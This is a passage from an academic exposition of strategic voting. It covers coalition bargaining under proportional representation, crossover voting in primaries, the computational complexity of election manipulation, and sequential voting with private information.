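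A party's payoff is its benefits minus the squared distance between the policy and its platform. Voters care only about the policy.

Suppose the platforms are −2 for Left, 0 for Centre and 2 for Right, and the benefits of office are worth 30. Left has slightly more seats than Right, and Centre has the fewest. The table starts with the last attempt and gives the best offer each party could make:

| Attempt | Proposer | Partner | Policy | Benefits for Left, Centre, Right | Payoffs for Left, Centre, Right |
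|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Centre | Left | −1 | 1, 29, 0 | 0, 28, −9 |
| Second | Right | Left | 0 | 4, 0, 26 | 0, 0, 22 |
| First | Left | Centre | −1 | 29, 1, 0 | 28, 0, −9 |

In the third attempt, Centre could do equally well with Right as its partner, but that would not change the final policy.

Right would demand a lot to join Left in the first attempt, because if that attempt failed, Right would lead the next one and get a payoff of 22. Centre would get nothing from the next attempt, so Left can win its support with one unit of benefits, just enough to compensate it for the policy. The largest party therefore governs with the smallest, and the policy is halfway between their platforms. If Right were the largest party and Left the second-largest, the policy would be 1.

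In Austen-Smith and Banks's equilibrium, one party's platform is the median voter's favourite policy, and the other two are equally far from it on either side. The two outer parties tie for first place. The centre party gets just enough votes to enter parliament, and the rest of its supporters vote for one of the outer parties. In the example, the policy is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so the average outcome is the median voter's favourite policy, although no election produces it.

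### Why voters desert the nearest party

A voter at 0.4 on the line is closest to Centre, but in equilibrium she votes for Right. If she switched to Centre, Right would fall behind Left, and Left would lead the government. She would get −1 for certain instead of an even chance of −1 or 1. Her vote would not help Centre, which would still be the smallest party.

A voter at 0.1 who votes for Centre has a different reason not to switch. Centre has only just enough votes to win seats and would get none without hers. If she voted for Right, Right would win a majority and set the policy at 2, which is worse for her than an even chance of −1 or 1.

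Many voters could do better by coordinating, although none can do better alone. If enough of Right's voters switched to Centre to make it the second-largest party, the policy would be 0. Left would then govern with Right, the new smallest party, because Centre would demand more to join. If voters, like parties, dislike a policy in proportion to its squared distance from their favourite, every voter, even at the extremes, prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of −1 or 1 because it removes the risk.

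*Policy Dynamics and Inefficiency in a Parliamentary Democracy with Proportional Representation* (Baron, Diermeier and Fong, 2007) describes two other reasons to vote for a party other than one's favourite. A moderate conservative may vote for a centrist party so that the conservatives must govern with it rather than alone. A supporter of a small party may vote for a larger party that would bring the small one into government.

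### When the policy in force affects the coalition

Austen-Smith and Banks assumed that parties try to form a government in order of size, which is not true everywhere. Hughes (2012), in *Voting in Legislative Elections under Plurality Rule*, cites a study by Daniel Diermeier and Antonio Merlo of 313 government formations in Western Europe between 1945 and 1997. Random selection of the first proposer, with larger parties more likely to be selected, fits their data better than a fixed order by size. But the constitutions of Greece and Bulgaria prescribe a fixed order, and following one is a strong norm in the UK and India.

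In David Baron and Daniel Diermeier's 2001 model, policy has two dimensions and the policy in force affects the negotiations. The government may be a bare majority, a larger coalition or one that includes every party, depending on the policy in force. Baron, Diermeier and Fong extended the model to two periods, so that the policy one government chooses becomes the starting point for the next.

The favourite policies of parties a, b and c lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. Each party again loses the squared distance between the policy and its favourite, but parties in the same government can compensate each other with benefits of office. A two-party government chooses the midpoint between its members' favourites, and a three-party government chooses the centre of the triangle.

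In the last period, the proposing party can calculate whether to include a third party. Moving the policy from the midpoint to the centre raises the first two parties' combined loss from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of 1/6. The third party's loss at the centre is 1/3. If the parties reach no deal, the policy in force continues, so the third party will pay up to its loss from that policy minus 1/3. Including it is worthwhile if this amount is more than 1/6, so its loss from the policy in force must be more than 1/2.

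Suppose the current policy is party a's favourite, which gives b and c a loss of 1 each. If party a proposes a government, it includes both b and c, and the new policy is the centre. If b or c proposes, those two govern without party a, which has little reason to pay for a change. The new policy is then the midpoint between b and c. Voters' favourite policies are spread evenly over a disc around the centre, so a majority prefers the centre to that midpoint. This majority votes for party a so that it will propose, although many of these voters are nearer to b or c.

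A government can exploit this by choosing a policy that will give it an advantage in the next election and the negotiations that follow. Baron and colleagues found that such a policy can be so extreme that every party would be better off in that period under a different one. The policy becomes more extreme as the parties care more about the future. But in their model, only governments without the support of every party choose policies this extreme.

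### Plurality elections in many districts

Bargaining after the election can make strategic voting less harmful when each district elects one member by plurality. In a single election with three candidates, voters may abandon any one of them, which can leave two extreme candidates as the only serious ones. Hughes studied voters who care about national policy rather than who represents their district.

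Suppose a parliament has five single-seat districts, and Left wins two of the first four, Centre one and Right one. If the fifth district elects Left, Left has a majority and carries out its platform. If it elects Centre or Right, no party has a majority, and the parties agree on Centre's policy, provided that they are patient and bargain only over policy. The fifth district therefore has three candidates but only two possible policies to choose between. A right-wing voter there loses nothing by helping Centre beat Left, because electing Right would lead to the same policy.

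Hughes proved that if Centre wins at least one seat, Left or Right can carry out its platform only if most voters in most districts prefer that platform to Centre's. If Left or Right is a serious candidate in fewer than half of the districts, every voter chooses the better of the policies that her vote could bring about. When parties also bargain over the benefits of office, this holds only if Left or Right is a serious candidate in fewer than a quarter of the districts.

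The order of proposals matters when politicians are impatient. With a fixed order, voters know that the largest party will lead the coalition, and the coalition's policy may be close to what that party would do alone. Voters then have little reason to give the party a majority, so coalitions are more common. If the order is random, a coalition's policy is uncertain, and cautious voters may prefer a single party whose policy they know.

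### Pacts before the election

Parties can also agree before the election on how to share seats. Bandyopadhyay, Chatterjee and Sjöström (2011), in *Pre-electoral Coalitions and Post-election Bargaining*, studied pacts between three parties. The partners can commit to a division of seats, but not to a policy or a division of offices. After the election, any party can leave its partner and join another government.

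Parties form pacts partly to avoid splitting the vote. Vote splitting matters less under proportional representation, but parties form pacts there too, because the number of seats each party has affects the later bargaining. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that the partners are not always the two parties with the most similar views. This is possible because a pact to share seats does not commit them to govern together.

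The median party does well in a two-party government when it can credibly threaten to change partners. It can do this if ideology matters little or if the party left out of the government has similar views. If ideology matters a lot and the left and right parties are far apart, the median party may govern alone, because each of the other two would rather accept that than see its opponent in government.

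Under plurality, pacts can remove the need for voters to vote strategically, because the parties decide in advance who stands in each district. Hughes left pacts out of his model because the main parties in the UK and Canada generally do not make them. In the UK's 2010 election, the three largest parties all stood in 631 of the 650 districts.

### Evidence from voters

Voters can behave as these models predict only if they have some idea of which coalitions are likely. Fortunato, Lee and Stevenson (2026), in *How Voters Predict Coalition Bargaining Outcomes*, tested this in survey experiments with more than 20,000 people in ten countries. Respondents expected a majority coalition of parties with compatible views, with a prime minister from the largest party. A model based on these cues correctly predicted the coalition that respondents expected in up to 41% of cases. For comparison, five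 parties can form 31 different governments.

The importance of each cue varied between countries in line with how governments form there. This fits the interpretation of subgame-perfect equilibrium in which people learn from experience what tends to follow an election. It gives less support to the idea that voters calculate how the parties will bargain. The 41% figure measures expectations and does not show how many people based their votes on them.

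Studies of actual elections suggest that such expectations do affect votes. In *Coalition-targeted Duvergerian voting*, Bargsted and Kedar used data on voters' expectations in Israel's 2006 election and found that those who thought their preferred party was unlikely to join the government often deserted it for the least bad of the parties that might. The effect remained after they controlled for voters' ideology and coalition preferences.

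A later survey in Israel questioned the same voters three times in 2019–2020. Harsgor, Itzkovitch-Malka and Tuttnauer used it to study people who switched parties between elections. Some switched to influence which party would lead the negotiations, and others to balance the policy they expected from the government.

In *Coalition-directed Voting under Uncertainty*, Bahnsen, Stoetzer and Gschwend (2025) found that people were less likely to support a party when they were unsure which government it would join. In an experiment during Germany's 2021 election campaign, this happened even when the uncertain prospects were as good on average as the certain ones. This matters because equilibrium predictions can depend on how voters value a lottery between two governments.

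Many voters may think about coalitions only when something brings them to mind. Gschwend and Meffert (2024) measured how quickly survey respondents answered questions about their preferences. Respondents took longer to rate coalitions than parties, but they rated existing coalitions about as quickly as parties. Gschwend and Meffert conclude that parties can make voters give more weight to particular coalitions by signalling an intention to form them.

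## Primary elections followed by a general election

Parties influence a general election by choosing who stands in it. When they choose through primaries, a voter who looks ahead has to consider how each possible nominee would do against the other parties' possible nominees.

In Cleveland and colleagues' model, each party nominates one of its own politicians by plurality. The nominees then compete in a general election, also by plurality, and a fixed order breaks all ties. Voters care who wins the general election and may also have a cost of voting.

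A voter's strategy consists of a ballot for each primary and a rule for the general election that covers every possible set of nominees. Twenty parties with two politicians each can produce more than a million such sets, so Cleveland and colleagues usually describe the rule by a ranked list of politicians, with the voter supporting whichever nominee ranks highest.

In a closed primary, only voters registered with the party can take part, while in an open primary, voters choose a party's primary at the time of voting. The model also lets a voter take part in several parties' primaries, which matters for some of the results.

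### Two ways to improve on a sincere vote

Cleveland and colleagues give an example with four voters and four politicians on a left–right line. Party 1's politicians are *a*, at position 10, and *b*, at 6. Party 2's are *c*, at 4, and *d*, at 0. Voters 1 to 4 are at 0, 4, 6 and 10, and each wants a winner as close to her as possible. Ties go to the politician whose letter comes first in the alphabet.

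Suppose everyone votes for the politician at her own position. Both primaries end in one-to-one ties, so a and c become the nominees. In the general election, c beats a by three votes to one, which is a poor result for voter 4. The table shows what she could achieve with other primary ballots:

| Voter 4's primary ballot | Nominees | General election | Winner's distance from voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
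| a (sincere) | a and c | c wins 3–1 | 6 |
| b | b and c | 2–2, b wins the tie | 4 |
| d | b and d | b wins 3–1 | 4 |
| a and d, if she may vote in both primaries | a and d | 2–2, a wins the tie | 0 |

Voter 4 can vote for b, her own party's moderate, who has a better chance against c. She can also cross over and vote for d to help a weak opponent win the other party's nomination. Crossing over also helps b, because a loses her vote in party 1's primary.

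In this example, voter 4 could get the same result by abstaining, since b would still win the nomination and then the tie with c. But if ties between b and c went to c, only the crossover ballot would elect b.

The two ballots also differ in stability. If each voter may take part in only one primary and voter 4 votes for b, no voter can gain by changing her ballot. If voter 4 votes for d, voter 1 can cross over in the other direction and vote for a. Both primaries are then tied again, a and c become the nominees, and c wins.

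### When all parties vote on the same day

If the primaries are simultaneous, a manipulator who knows everyone else's plans has to find her best combination of primary ballots. Cleveland and colleagues proved that, if she can vote in any number of primaries, it is NP-complete to decide whether she can get a result at least as good as a given one.

The proof turns a logical formula into an election. Each variable becomes a party with two politicians, "true" and "false", and the manipulator is the only voter in its primary. Two more parties have one politician each, called Yes and No here. If the formula has three clauses, Yes and No have four fixed supporters each, and the manipulator adds a fifth vote for Yes.

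There is also one voter for each clause, who votes for a nominee who makes her clause true if there is one, and otherwise for No. If the nominees make all three clauses true, Yes wins by five votes to four. If any clause is false, No has at least five votes and wins any tie. The manipulator can therefore elect Yes exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

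Checking a proposed Nash equilibrium is also hard, unlike in a single simultaneous plurality vote. A voter who can vote or abstain in each of twenty primaries, with two politicians in each, has about 3.5 billion possible combinations of choices. Cleveland and colleagues proved that checking is coNP-complete. Finding a better ballot for one voter gives a short proof that the proposal is not an equilibrium, but there may be no short proof that a proposal is an equilibrium.

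The hardness proof uses the same election and starts with the manipulator choosing "false" for every variable. She has no reason to change her choice if and only if no other choice would make the formula true. The starting choice must not already make the formula true, so the proof adds a variable that has to be true.

### When no pair of nominees is stable

In the earlier example with no stable pair of nominees, one voter chooses between a₁ and a₃ for the odd party and another chooses between a₂ and a₄ for the even party. Four fixed voters produce the cycle in the general election. Their preference lists start with a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ respectively and continue in numerical order, returning to a₁ after a₄. These four voters therefore split three to one whichever nominees face each other.

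The example depends on closed primaries. If both strategic voters could vote in both primaries and ties went to the lower number, the odd voter could vote for a₁ and a₂ and win whatever the even voter did. Cleveland and colleagues give another example for open primaries with free voting, but replace the fixed tie-breaking order with a cycle in each party, such as a₁ over a₃, a₃ over a₅ and a₅ over a₁. Each voter can then always change the nominees so that her own party wins.

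Cleveland and colleagues prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Their proof combines the four-politician cycle with a formula. The odd voter sets some of the variables by choosing nominees in their parties, and the even voter sets the rest. The odd party starts with a one-vote lead in the general election. Each clause has four voters, who support a nominee that makes the clause true if there is one. If the clause is false, they follow the four cyclic lists instead and split three to one between the odd and even parties.

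Suppose the odd voter can choose values that make every clause true whatever the even voter does. The odd party then always wins by one vote, so there is an equilibrium. If she has no such values, no set of ballots is stable:

- If the odd party is winning, the even voter can make a clause false and choose the nominee who benefits from the split. Even one false clause is enough to turn the odd party's one-vote lead into a one-vote defeat.
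- If the even party is winning, some clause must be false. The odd voter can switch her party's nominee, which turns the split in her favour.

Whether an equilibrium exists is therefore a second-level question: is there an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y?

### When voters can respond to earlier primaries

The problem changes if parties nominate one after another and voters see the results. In Cleveland and colleagues' model, voters see only who won each primary, not how anyone voted. With two parties of three politicians each, a voter then needs a general election plan for only nine possible pairs of nominees.

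Seeing earlier results can change what a voter can guarantee. Suppose a rival party will nominate either a northerner or a southerner, and the manipulator's party will win the general election only if its nominee comes from the same region as the rival's. If the manipulator controls her party's primary, she can guarantee a win by matching the rival's choice when her party nominates second, but not when she must vote before the rival's result is known.

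As in the formula game, the order of the quantifiers accounts for the difference. When she must commit, "there is a nominee" comes before "for every rival".

With more primaries, the manipulator may have to choose a first nominee such that, whatever her opponents do in the second primary, she can choose a third nominee, and so on. Each stage where the opponents act adds another quantifier. Cleveland and colleagues proved that deciding whether she can guarantee a given result is PSPACE-complete if the number of primaries is unlimited.

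The proof again uses the election between Yes and No. The manipulator chooses the nominee for each "there exists" variable, and an opponent chooses the nominee for each "for all" variable. They choose in the order the variables appear in the formula, so the manipulator can guarantee that Yes wins exactly when the formula is true. Because every variable has its own primary with two politicians, this proof does not need the restriction on ballots that Elkind used for a single plurality election.

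If the opponent wants No to win, the manipulator can guarantee Yes exactly when Yes wins in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium winner is therefore PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE). The problem remains PSPACE-hard even if nobody may vote in more than one primary. Each variable party can have its own strategic voter, and voters on the same side can share the same preferences. Backward induction then gives the same winner as with two players.

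If all voters must fix their primary ballots in advance, the manipulator needs a combination of ballots that works against every combination her opponents could cast. This question has only two quantifiers, however many primaries there are, which places it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Commitment therefore makes the calculation easier in theory. But she can never guarantee more by committing, because a voter who sees the results can always ignore them.

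### A problem with the existence theorem

Cleveland and colleagues also state that deciding whether sequential primaries have a subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomising is PSPACE-complete. Their proof reuses the cycle and the clause voters from the simultaneous case, and the odd and even voters take turns setting the variables. Cleveland and colleagues claim that an equilibrium exists exactly when the quantified formula is true.

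If only one strategic voter acts at each stage and everyone sees the earlier results, Kuhn's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whether the formula is true or false. The proof is then wrong to conclude that there is no equilibrium when the formula is false. It shows that the even voter can prevent the odd party from winning, which rules out equilibria in which the odd party wins but not those in which the even party wins.

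*Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) proves that in plurality votes with a fixed tie-breaking order, voters with equal weight always reach a Nash equilibrium if they revise their ballots one at a time, each choosing her best reply. Therefore, when these voters vote simultaneously, there is at least one equilibrium without randomising, even if some of the ballots are fixed.

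This result extends to a series of primaries with one party per stage. Once the later stages are solved, each possible nominee leads to a known final winner, so the current primary is an ordinary plurality vote. Choosing an equilibrium at each stage, from the last to the first, produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole procedure. If voting is free and ties follow a fixed order, such an equilibrium therefore always exists, so deciding whether one exists cannot be PSPACE-complete.

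For there to be no equilibrium, at least one of these conditions has to change, for example by having two parties nominate at the same time. The published construction has two parties that could do so, the odd party with a₁ and a₃ and the even party with a₂ and a₄. But all the stages it lists are for the variable parties, and each has a single mover. It does not say when these two top parties nominate. The table shows how the timing affects the result:

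| When the two top parties nominate | When an equilibrium without randomising exists |
|---|---|
| At separate stages | Always |
| Together, after all the variable parties | Only if the clauses are true for every choice of values |
| Together, before all the variable parties | Exactly when the quantified formula is true |

In the second case, a false clause leaves the top parties with the unstable choice from the four-politician example. Subgame perfection requires an equilibrium after every history, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if any clause can be made false, even if nobody would ever make it false. This is easy to check, because a clause can be made false unless it contains both a variable and its negation.

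The third case repairs the proof. After the top parties have nominated, the remaining stages have one mover each, so the winner is determined. If the formula is true, the odd voter can make every clause true, and her party wins regardless of which top politicians are nominated. If the formula is false, the even voter can make a clause false, and the party favoured by the split between the two top nominees wins. The first stage then has no stable pair of nominees, so the whole procedure has no equilibrium.

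The existence problem is therefore PSPACE-hard for calendars in which two parties can vote on the same day, but not for the published model's calendar, in which only one party votes at a time. The theorem about guaranteeing a result does not have this limitation.

### Few parties and few primaries

The hardness proofs use a separate party for each variable, so encoding a formula with ten variables takes at least twelve parties. Real elections rarely have that many primaries. With two parties of ten politicians each, a manipulator has only 121 combinations of primary ballots to try, even if she can vote or abstain in each primary.

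Her choice is even simpler if she can vote in only one primary, as in Wisconsin. She then has at most one option for each politician, plus abstaining, so her best response is easy to find no matter how many parties there are.

Working backward is also quick when there are few stages. Four parties with five politicians each can produce 625 sets of nominees, and a primary takes place at only 156 points. Cleveland and colleagues state that the existence problem remains hard, at some level of the polynomial hierarchy, for a fixed number of stages. But with one party and one strategic voter per stage, a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The problem could be hard with few stages only if many parties held primaries on the same day.

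Cleveland and colleagues suggest that the hardness may protect against manipulation, but they accept that small numbers of parties and stages may weaken this protection. In practice, uncertainty may be a greater obstacle to manipulation. In the example, voter 4 has to know that both primaries would otherwise be tied and that b would do better than a against c. *Complexity and Behaviour in Strategic Models of Elections* (Cleveland, 2026) lists how to vote in a primary under uncertainty and the effects of coordinated groups of voters as questions for future research.

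*Open primaries and crossover voting* (Cho and Kang, 2015) models two parties that hold primaries at the same time, with two candidates each. Voters do not know how many others will take part. Cho and Kang distinguish hedging, which is voting for the other party's moderate, from raiding, which is voting for its extreme candidate. Voter 4's ballot for d is an example of raiding. Cho and Kang find that the kind of crossover voting in equilibrium depends on the candidates' positions and on how uncertain the outcome is.

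### How often voters cross over

Most studies of US primaries find little crossover voting and even less raiding. Using surveys, exit polls and county results from 1980 to 1996, Alvarez and Nagler (1997) found in *Analysis of Crossover and Strategic Voting* that crossover voting was rare and not much more common in open primaries than in closed ones. Griffiths (2026), in *Party Insiders Just Torched the Biggest Excuse Against Open Primaries*, quotes their paper as reporting that fewer than 2% of voters engaged in raiding in the 1988 Super Tuesday primaries.

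Wisconsin is a useful test because it has no party registration, so voters can freely choose a primary. Marquette Law School's *Crossover voting is uncommon, even in Wisconsin’s wide-open primaries* (2023) reports the share of each party's supporters who planned to vote in the other party's primary:

| Primary | Republicans planning to cross over | Democrats planning to cross over |
|---|---|---|
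| April 2016 | about 2% | 3% |
| August 2018 | under 2% | under 2% |
| 2020 presidential | about 5% | 2% |

Republicans had more reason to cross over in 2020, because Donald Trump's renomination was a formality and the Democratic contest was competitive. Crossover voters from both parties tended to have views between those of Republicans and Democrats who voted in their own party's primary. Marquette Law School concludes that they probably just preferred a candidate in the other party's primary.

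People may be more willing to consider crossing over than these figures suggest. In a survey by The Harris Poll (2024) before the Illinois presidential primary, 36% of Cook County residents said they were at least somewhat likely to cross over. But people can easily say this without doing it, and the survey did not measure how many actually crossed over.

Crossover voting is more common when a voter's own party has little chance of winning. Thornburg's *The Dynamics of Hidden Partisanship and Crossover Voting in Semi-Closed Primaries* (2023) studies states where unaffiliated voters can choose either party's primary. Many Democrats in Republican states and Republicans in Democratic states use this option to vote in the stronger party's primary. In California's 2012 Assembly races, 5.5% of Democrats and 7.6% of Republicans voted for a candidate from the other party, according to the Los Angeles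 Times' *Conniving by crossover voters is more myth than threat* (2015). Most did so because their own party had too few registered voters to compete.

If the stronger party's nominee is certain to win the general election, its primary decides the winner. Backward induction predicts that a voter will take part in that primary and, if only two candidates are serious, vote for the one she prefers. Someone who simply likes that candidate would cast the same ballot, so the lack of raiding does not show that crossover voters ignore the general election.

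A small share of voters can matter in a close race. An Associated Press analysis found that more than 37,000 people who voted in Georgia's 2022 Republican primary had voted in the Democratic primary two years earlier. According to the Randolph Record's *Democrats voting in GOP primaries might have tilted results in some races* (2022), these voters played an important part in defeating Trump's preferred candidate for secretary of state. In Colorado the same year, thousands of Democrats reportedly gave up their party registration to oppose Representative Lauren Boebert in the Republican primary, but she won.

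Campaigns can persuade some people to cross over. *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* (Cohen and Markovits 2025) reports a field experiment, run with a political action committee, on 83,800 New Hampshire voters who were not registered with a party but were likely to vote Democratic in general elections. Encouragement raised their turnout in the Republican primary by 1.6 percentage points and lowered their turnout in the Democratic one by 0.5 points. Cohen and Markovits estimate that each Republican primary vote cast by a Democratic-leaning voter gained the more moderate candidate a net 0.75 votes, so these voters were mostly hedging rather than raiding.

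Evidence on whether voters choose strategically within their own party is mixed. In her dissertation, *The Political Behavior of Elites and Voters in U.S. Primary Elections* (2025), Cohen reports six survey experiments in which voters treated information about electability as another reason to support the candidate they already preferred, rather than switching to the one with the best chance in the general election. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem* describes research by Laurel Harbridge-Yong in which primary voters did use such information strategically. Cohen suggests that voters may be more willing to act strategically outside their own party. If so, someone in voter 4's position might find it easier to cross over than to abandon her favourite for her own party's moderate.

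## Sequential procedures when preferences are not known

A strategic voter can use subgame-perfect equilibrium to predict later votes only if she knows what the later voters want. Without that knowledge, she can look for a ballot that protects her whatever the others want, or she can form beliefs about what they want and revise those beliefs as they vote.

### Securing a result whatever later voters do

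Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2013), in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, take the first approach. They consider a coalition of manipulators who share one ranking and vote one at a time, with outsiders voting in between. When a member's turn comes, she has seen every earlier ballot and knows which remaining voters belong to her coalition, but she does not know what the outsiders want.

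The coalition chooses a candidate d as the worst it would accept. The online manipulation problem is to decide whether the coalition member now voting has a ballot that secures a winner the coalition likes at least as much as d, whatever the outsiders do. Her partners can help by adjusting their ballots when their turns come. A tie for first place counts as winning. By testing different candidates as d, she can find the best result the coalition can guarantee.

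Suppose a coalition ranks the candidates in the order Alice, Ted, Carol, Bob, and the plurality vote so far is Alice 3, Ted 4, Carol 5 and Bob 2. Two coalition members and one outsider have yet to vote. The coalition cannot guarantee a win for Alice, because she can reach only 5 votes and the outsider can raise Carol to 6. But if both members vote for Ted, he also reaches 6, so the coalition can guarantee a result at least as good as Ted.

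This guarantee is the subgame-perfect result of a two-player game in which all the outsiders act as one opponent who wants to stop the coalition. Real outsiders may want different things, so the guarantee can be much worse than what a well-informed voter could get. In the earlier three-candidate cycle, the first of three voters secured her second choice by predicting how the others would respond. Without knowing their preferences, she can guarantee nothing, because the other two could together elect any candidate. The worst-case approach therefore gives her no reason to prefer one ballot to another.

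### How hard it is to find a guarantee

As in sequential primaries, the calculation has the same form as the formula game. Consecutive voters on the same side share a quantifier, and each switch between the coalition and the outsiders adds another.

If a computer can quickly find the winner from the completed ballots, the online problem is in PSPACE. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also constructed an artificial voting rule for which the problem is PSPACE-complete. The rule treats one candidate's name as a logical formula and the ballots as true-or-false values, and it elects everybody if the formula is true and nobody if it is false.

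If k manipulators have yet to vote, the problem has at most 2k alternating quantifiers, so it is in level 2k of the polynomial hierarchy. If a manipulator votes last, there is no final "for all", and the level drops by one.

The problem is much easier for several familiar rules:

| Rule | Votes count equally | Votes have different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| x-approval | Easy | NP-hard, except for plurality |
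| Veto, three candidates | Easy | A single NP question is enough |
| Veto, four or more candidates | Easy | May need a series of NP questions |

For x-approval with equal votes, a computer can simulate the rest of the election with a simple rule for each side. Coalition members approve the acceptable candidates first, starting with the strongest, and give any remaining approvals to the weakest unacceptable candidates. Outsiders follow the same rule with acceptable and unacceptable candidates swapped. The coalition can guarantee an acceptable winner exactly when this simulation produces one.

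But the coalition's members may not be able to choose their ballots in advance. Suppose each voter approves two of four candidates, the coalition wants a to win, and outsiders and members alternate, with an outsider voting first. If the outsider approves b and c, the next member must approve a and d to leave all four candidates tied. If the outsider approves c and d, the member must approve a and b. If each voter instead has a single veto, the coalition can choose all its ballots in advance.

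A small change to the goal can also make the problem harder. Under weighted plurality, the problem becomes coNP-hard if the coalition needs a sole winner, even with two candidates. The coalition must then know whether the outsiders could force a tie, which may depend on whether they can divide their weights into two equal sums.

Sometimes the coalition also does not know the order in which the remaining people will vote. This makes a guarantee harder to obtain, but it can make it easier to compute whether one exists. The worst order for the coalition is the one in which all its members vote before all the outsiders, because they then cannot react to the outsiders' votes. Ballots that work in this case also work in every other order. The problem is therefore to decide whether there are coalition ballots that succeed against all possible outsider ballots. This has only two quantifiers, so it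 is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, however many voters there are.

### Negotiating without knowing the other ranking

In a negotiation by alternating offers and vetoes, a party that knows only its own ranking can guarantee more than the first of three plurality voters could. But the equilibrium for known rankings no longer works, and no other pair of strategies is an equilibrium for every possible pair of rankings. Hazon and colleagues prove this with an example that has six options. Party 1 opens:

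- Party 1: o₆, o₃, o₄, o₅, o₂, o₁
- Party 2: o₄, o₅, o₃, o₆, o₂, o₁

When the rankings are known, the subgame-perfect result is o₄. If party 1's ranking were instead o₆, o₃, o₂, o₁, o₅, o₄, the result would be o₃. A pair of strategies that was subgame-perfect for every pair of rankings would have to produce o₄ in the first case and o₃ in the second. But then party 1, with its original ranking, could act as if it had the second one. Party 2 could not detect this, and party 1 would get o₃, which it prefers to o₄. The manipulator in the team vote gained similarly, by making her team negotiate with a false ranking.

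A party that does not know the other's preferences can still guarantee itself an option in the upper part of its own ranking by offering only such options and refusing all others. Hazon and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee anything better. If the other party's ranking is exactly the reverse, only one option lies in both upper parts, and each party ranks it last within its upper part.

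For the same reason, these strategies form what Hazon and colleagues call a robust-optimization equilibrium. Each party expects the other to follow its strategy but assumes the worst about the other's ranking. Neither can then improve its worst-case result by changing strategy.

If the two lower parts do not overlap, the parties reach the same result with or without information. Information matters when they do overlap, as in the second version of the earlier six-option example:

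- Party 1: o₆, o₅, o₄, o₃, o₂, o₁
- Party 2: o₁, o₃, o₆, o₂, o₄, o₅

When both parties knew these rankings, party 1 got o₆ by opening with o₂. If party 1 does not know party 2's ranking, it cannot risk opening with o₂, because party 2 might accept.

Suppose party 1 plays safe and only party 2 is informed. Party 2 knows that party 1 will accept any of o₆, o₅, o₄ and o₃, and its favourite among these is o₃. If party 1 opens with o₆, party 2 refuses and offers o₃, which party 1 accepts. In general, the informed party can get its favourite option from the other's upper part. If it opens, it offers that option. Otherwise, it refuses any different opening offer and then proposes its favourite.

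### Equilibrium with beliefs

Worst-case reasoning ignores how likely the worst case is. If a legislator thinks a colleague probably supports a bill, she may not want to prepare for his opposition. Her view of his position may also change when she sees how he votes.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends the logic of subgame-perfect equilibrium to such cases. It is needed because people's private information continues to affect what happens after a history, so the rest of the procedure may no longer be a separate game. The equilibrium consists of a strategy for each participant and a set of beliefs about what the others want or know. It has two requirements:

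- Wherever a participant acts, her strategy is best for her, given her beliefs at that point and the others' strategies.
- Beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, whenever the formula applies.

For example, suppose a voter is equally likely to be strongly or weakly opposed to a proposal. In equilibrium, he always votes "no" if he is strongly opposed and votes "no" half the time if he is weakly opposed. By Bayes' rule, the others must then believe after a "no" that he is strongly opposed with probability two-thirds. If the strategies never produce a "no", Bayes' rule does not determine what the others should believe after one, so the result can depend on the beliefs the analyst assumes.

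### Why earlier votes may not change later ones

Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that people who vote later may have no reason to use what they learn from earlier votes. In their model, a group votes on whether to adopt a proposal, and each member has some private information about its value. The members are alike before they receive this information. Dekel and Piccione proved that if all members use the same strategy in an equilibrium of the simultaneous vote, and that strategy uses their information, it remains an equilibrium when they vote in sequence, whatever the order.

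Suppose five members decide by majority. All want the proposal to pass only if it is good, and good and bad are equally likely at first. Each member receives a signal that is right 75% of the time and votes according to it. The first two vote "yes", and the third has a bad signal. Two good signals and one bad one imply a 75% chance that the proposal is good, so it may seem that she should vote "yes" too.

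However, her vote matters only if the last two members both vote "no". In that case there are two good signals and three bad ones, and the chance that the proposal is good is only 25%, so she should vote "no". In a simultaneous vote, she would also assume that the others had split two to two, the only case in which her vote is decisive. Seeing the earlier votes adds only knowledge of who voted which way, which is useless when all members are equally well informed.

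This differs from herding, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. A diner who follows a crowd into a restaurant cares about her own meal, so later diners' choices do not matter to her. A voter, however, shares the result with people who have yet to vote and who may still change it by voting on their own information.

If members could choose when to vote, any order could therefore arise in equilibrium. The result is stronger when a proposal needs unanimous support. A vote is then decisive only if everyone else votes "yes", so members need to consider only that case. Essentially all the equilibria are therefore the same in every order, even if some members are better informed than others.

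The theorem does not generally cover votes on three or more options, or majority votes with unequally informed members. It also does not rule out other equilibria in sequential voting, some of which are better. In one of Dekel and Piccione's examples, three members vote by majority on a proposal that is worth adopting only if all three have good signals. The first member votes "no" if her signal is good and "yes" if it is bad. The other two reject the proposal after a "yes" and vote according to their own signals after a "no". The proposal then passes exactly when all three signals are good, which no simultaneous vote can achieve.

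### What a small cost of voting changes

Dekel and Piccione's result still holds if members may abstain and voting is free, but not if voting has a cost. Marco Battaglini showed in *Sequential Voting with Abstention* (2005) that even a tiny cost generally leaves simultaneous and sequential votes with no equilibria in common.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, explain the reason with a simple condition. A member should vote for the option she thinks is right only if

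P × v × (q − ½) > c.

Here P is the probability that her vote is decisive, v is the value of a correct decision, q is the probability that her option is right if her vote is decisive, and c is the cost of voting. If c is zero, only the sign of q − ½ matters, and earlier votes do not change it. If c is positive, P also matters, and it depends on the earlier votes. For example, after two "yes" votes in a committee of three, the third member cannot change the result, so she should abstain.

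Battaglini and colleagues work out the equilibria for three members with signals that are right 75% of the time. A correct decision is worth 40 cents to each member, and a coin toss breaks ties. The last two columns of the table follow from the equilibrium strategies:

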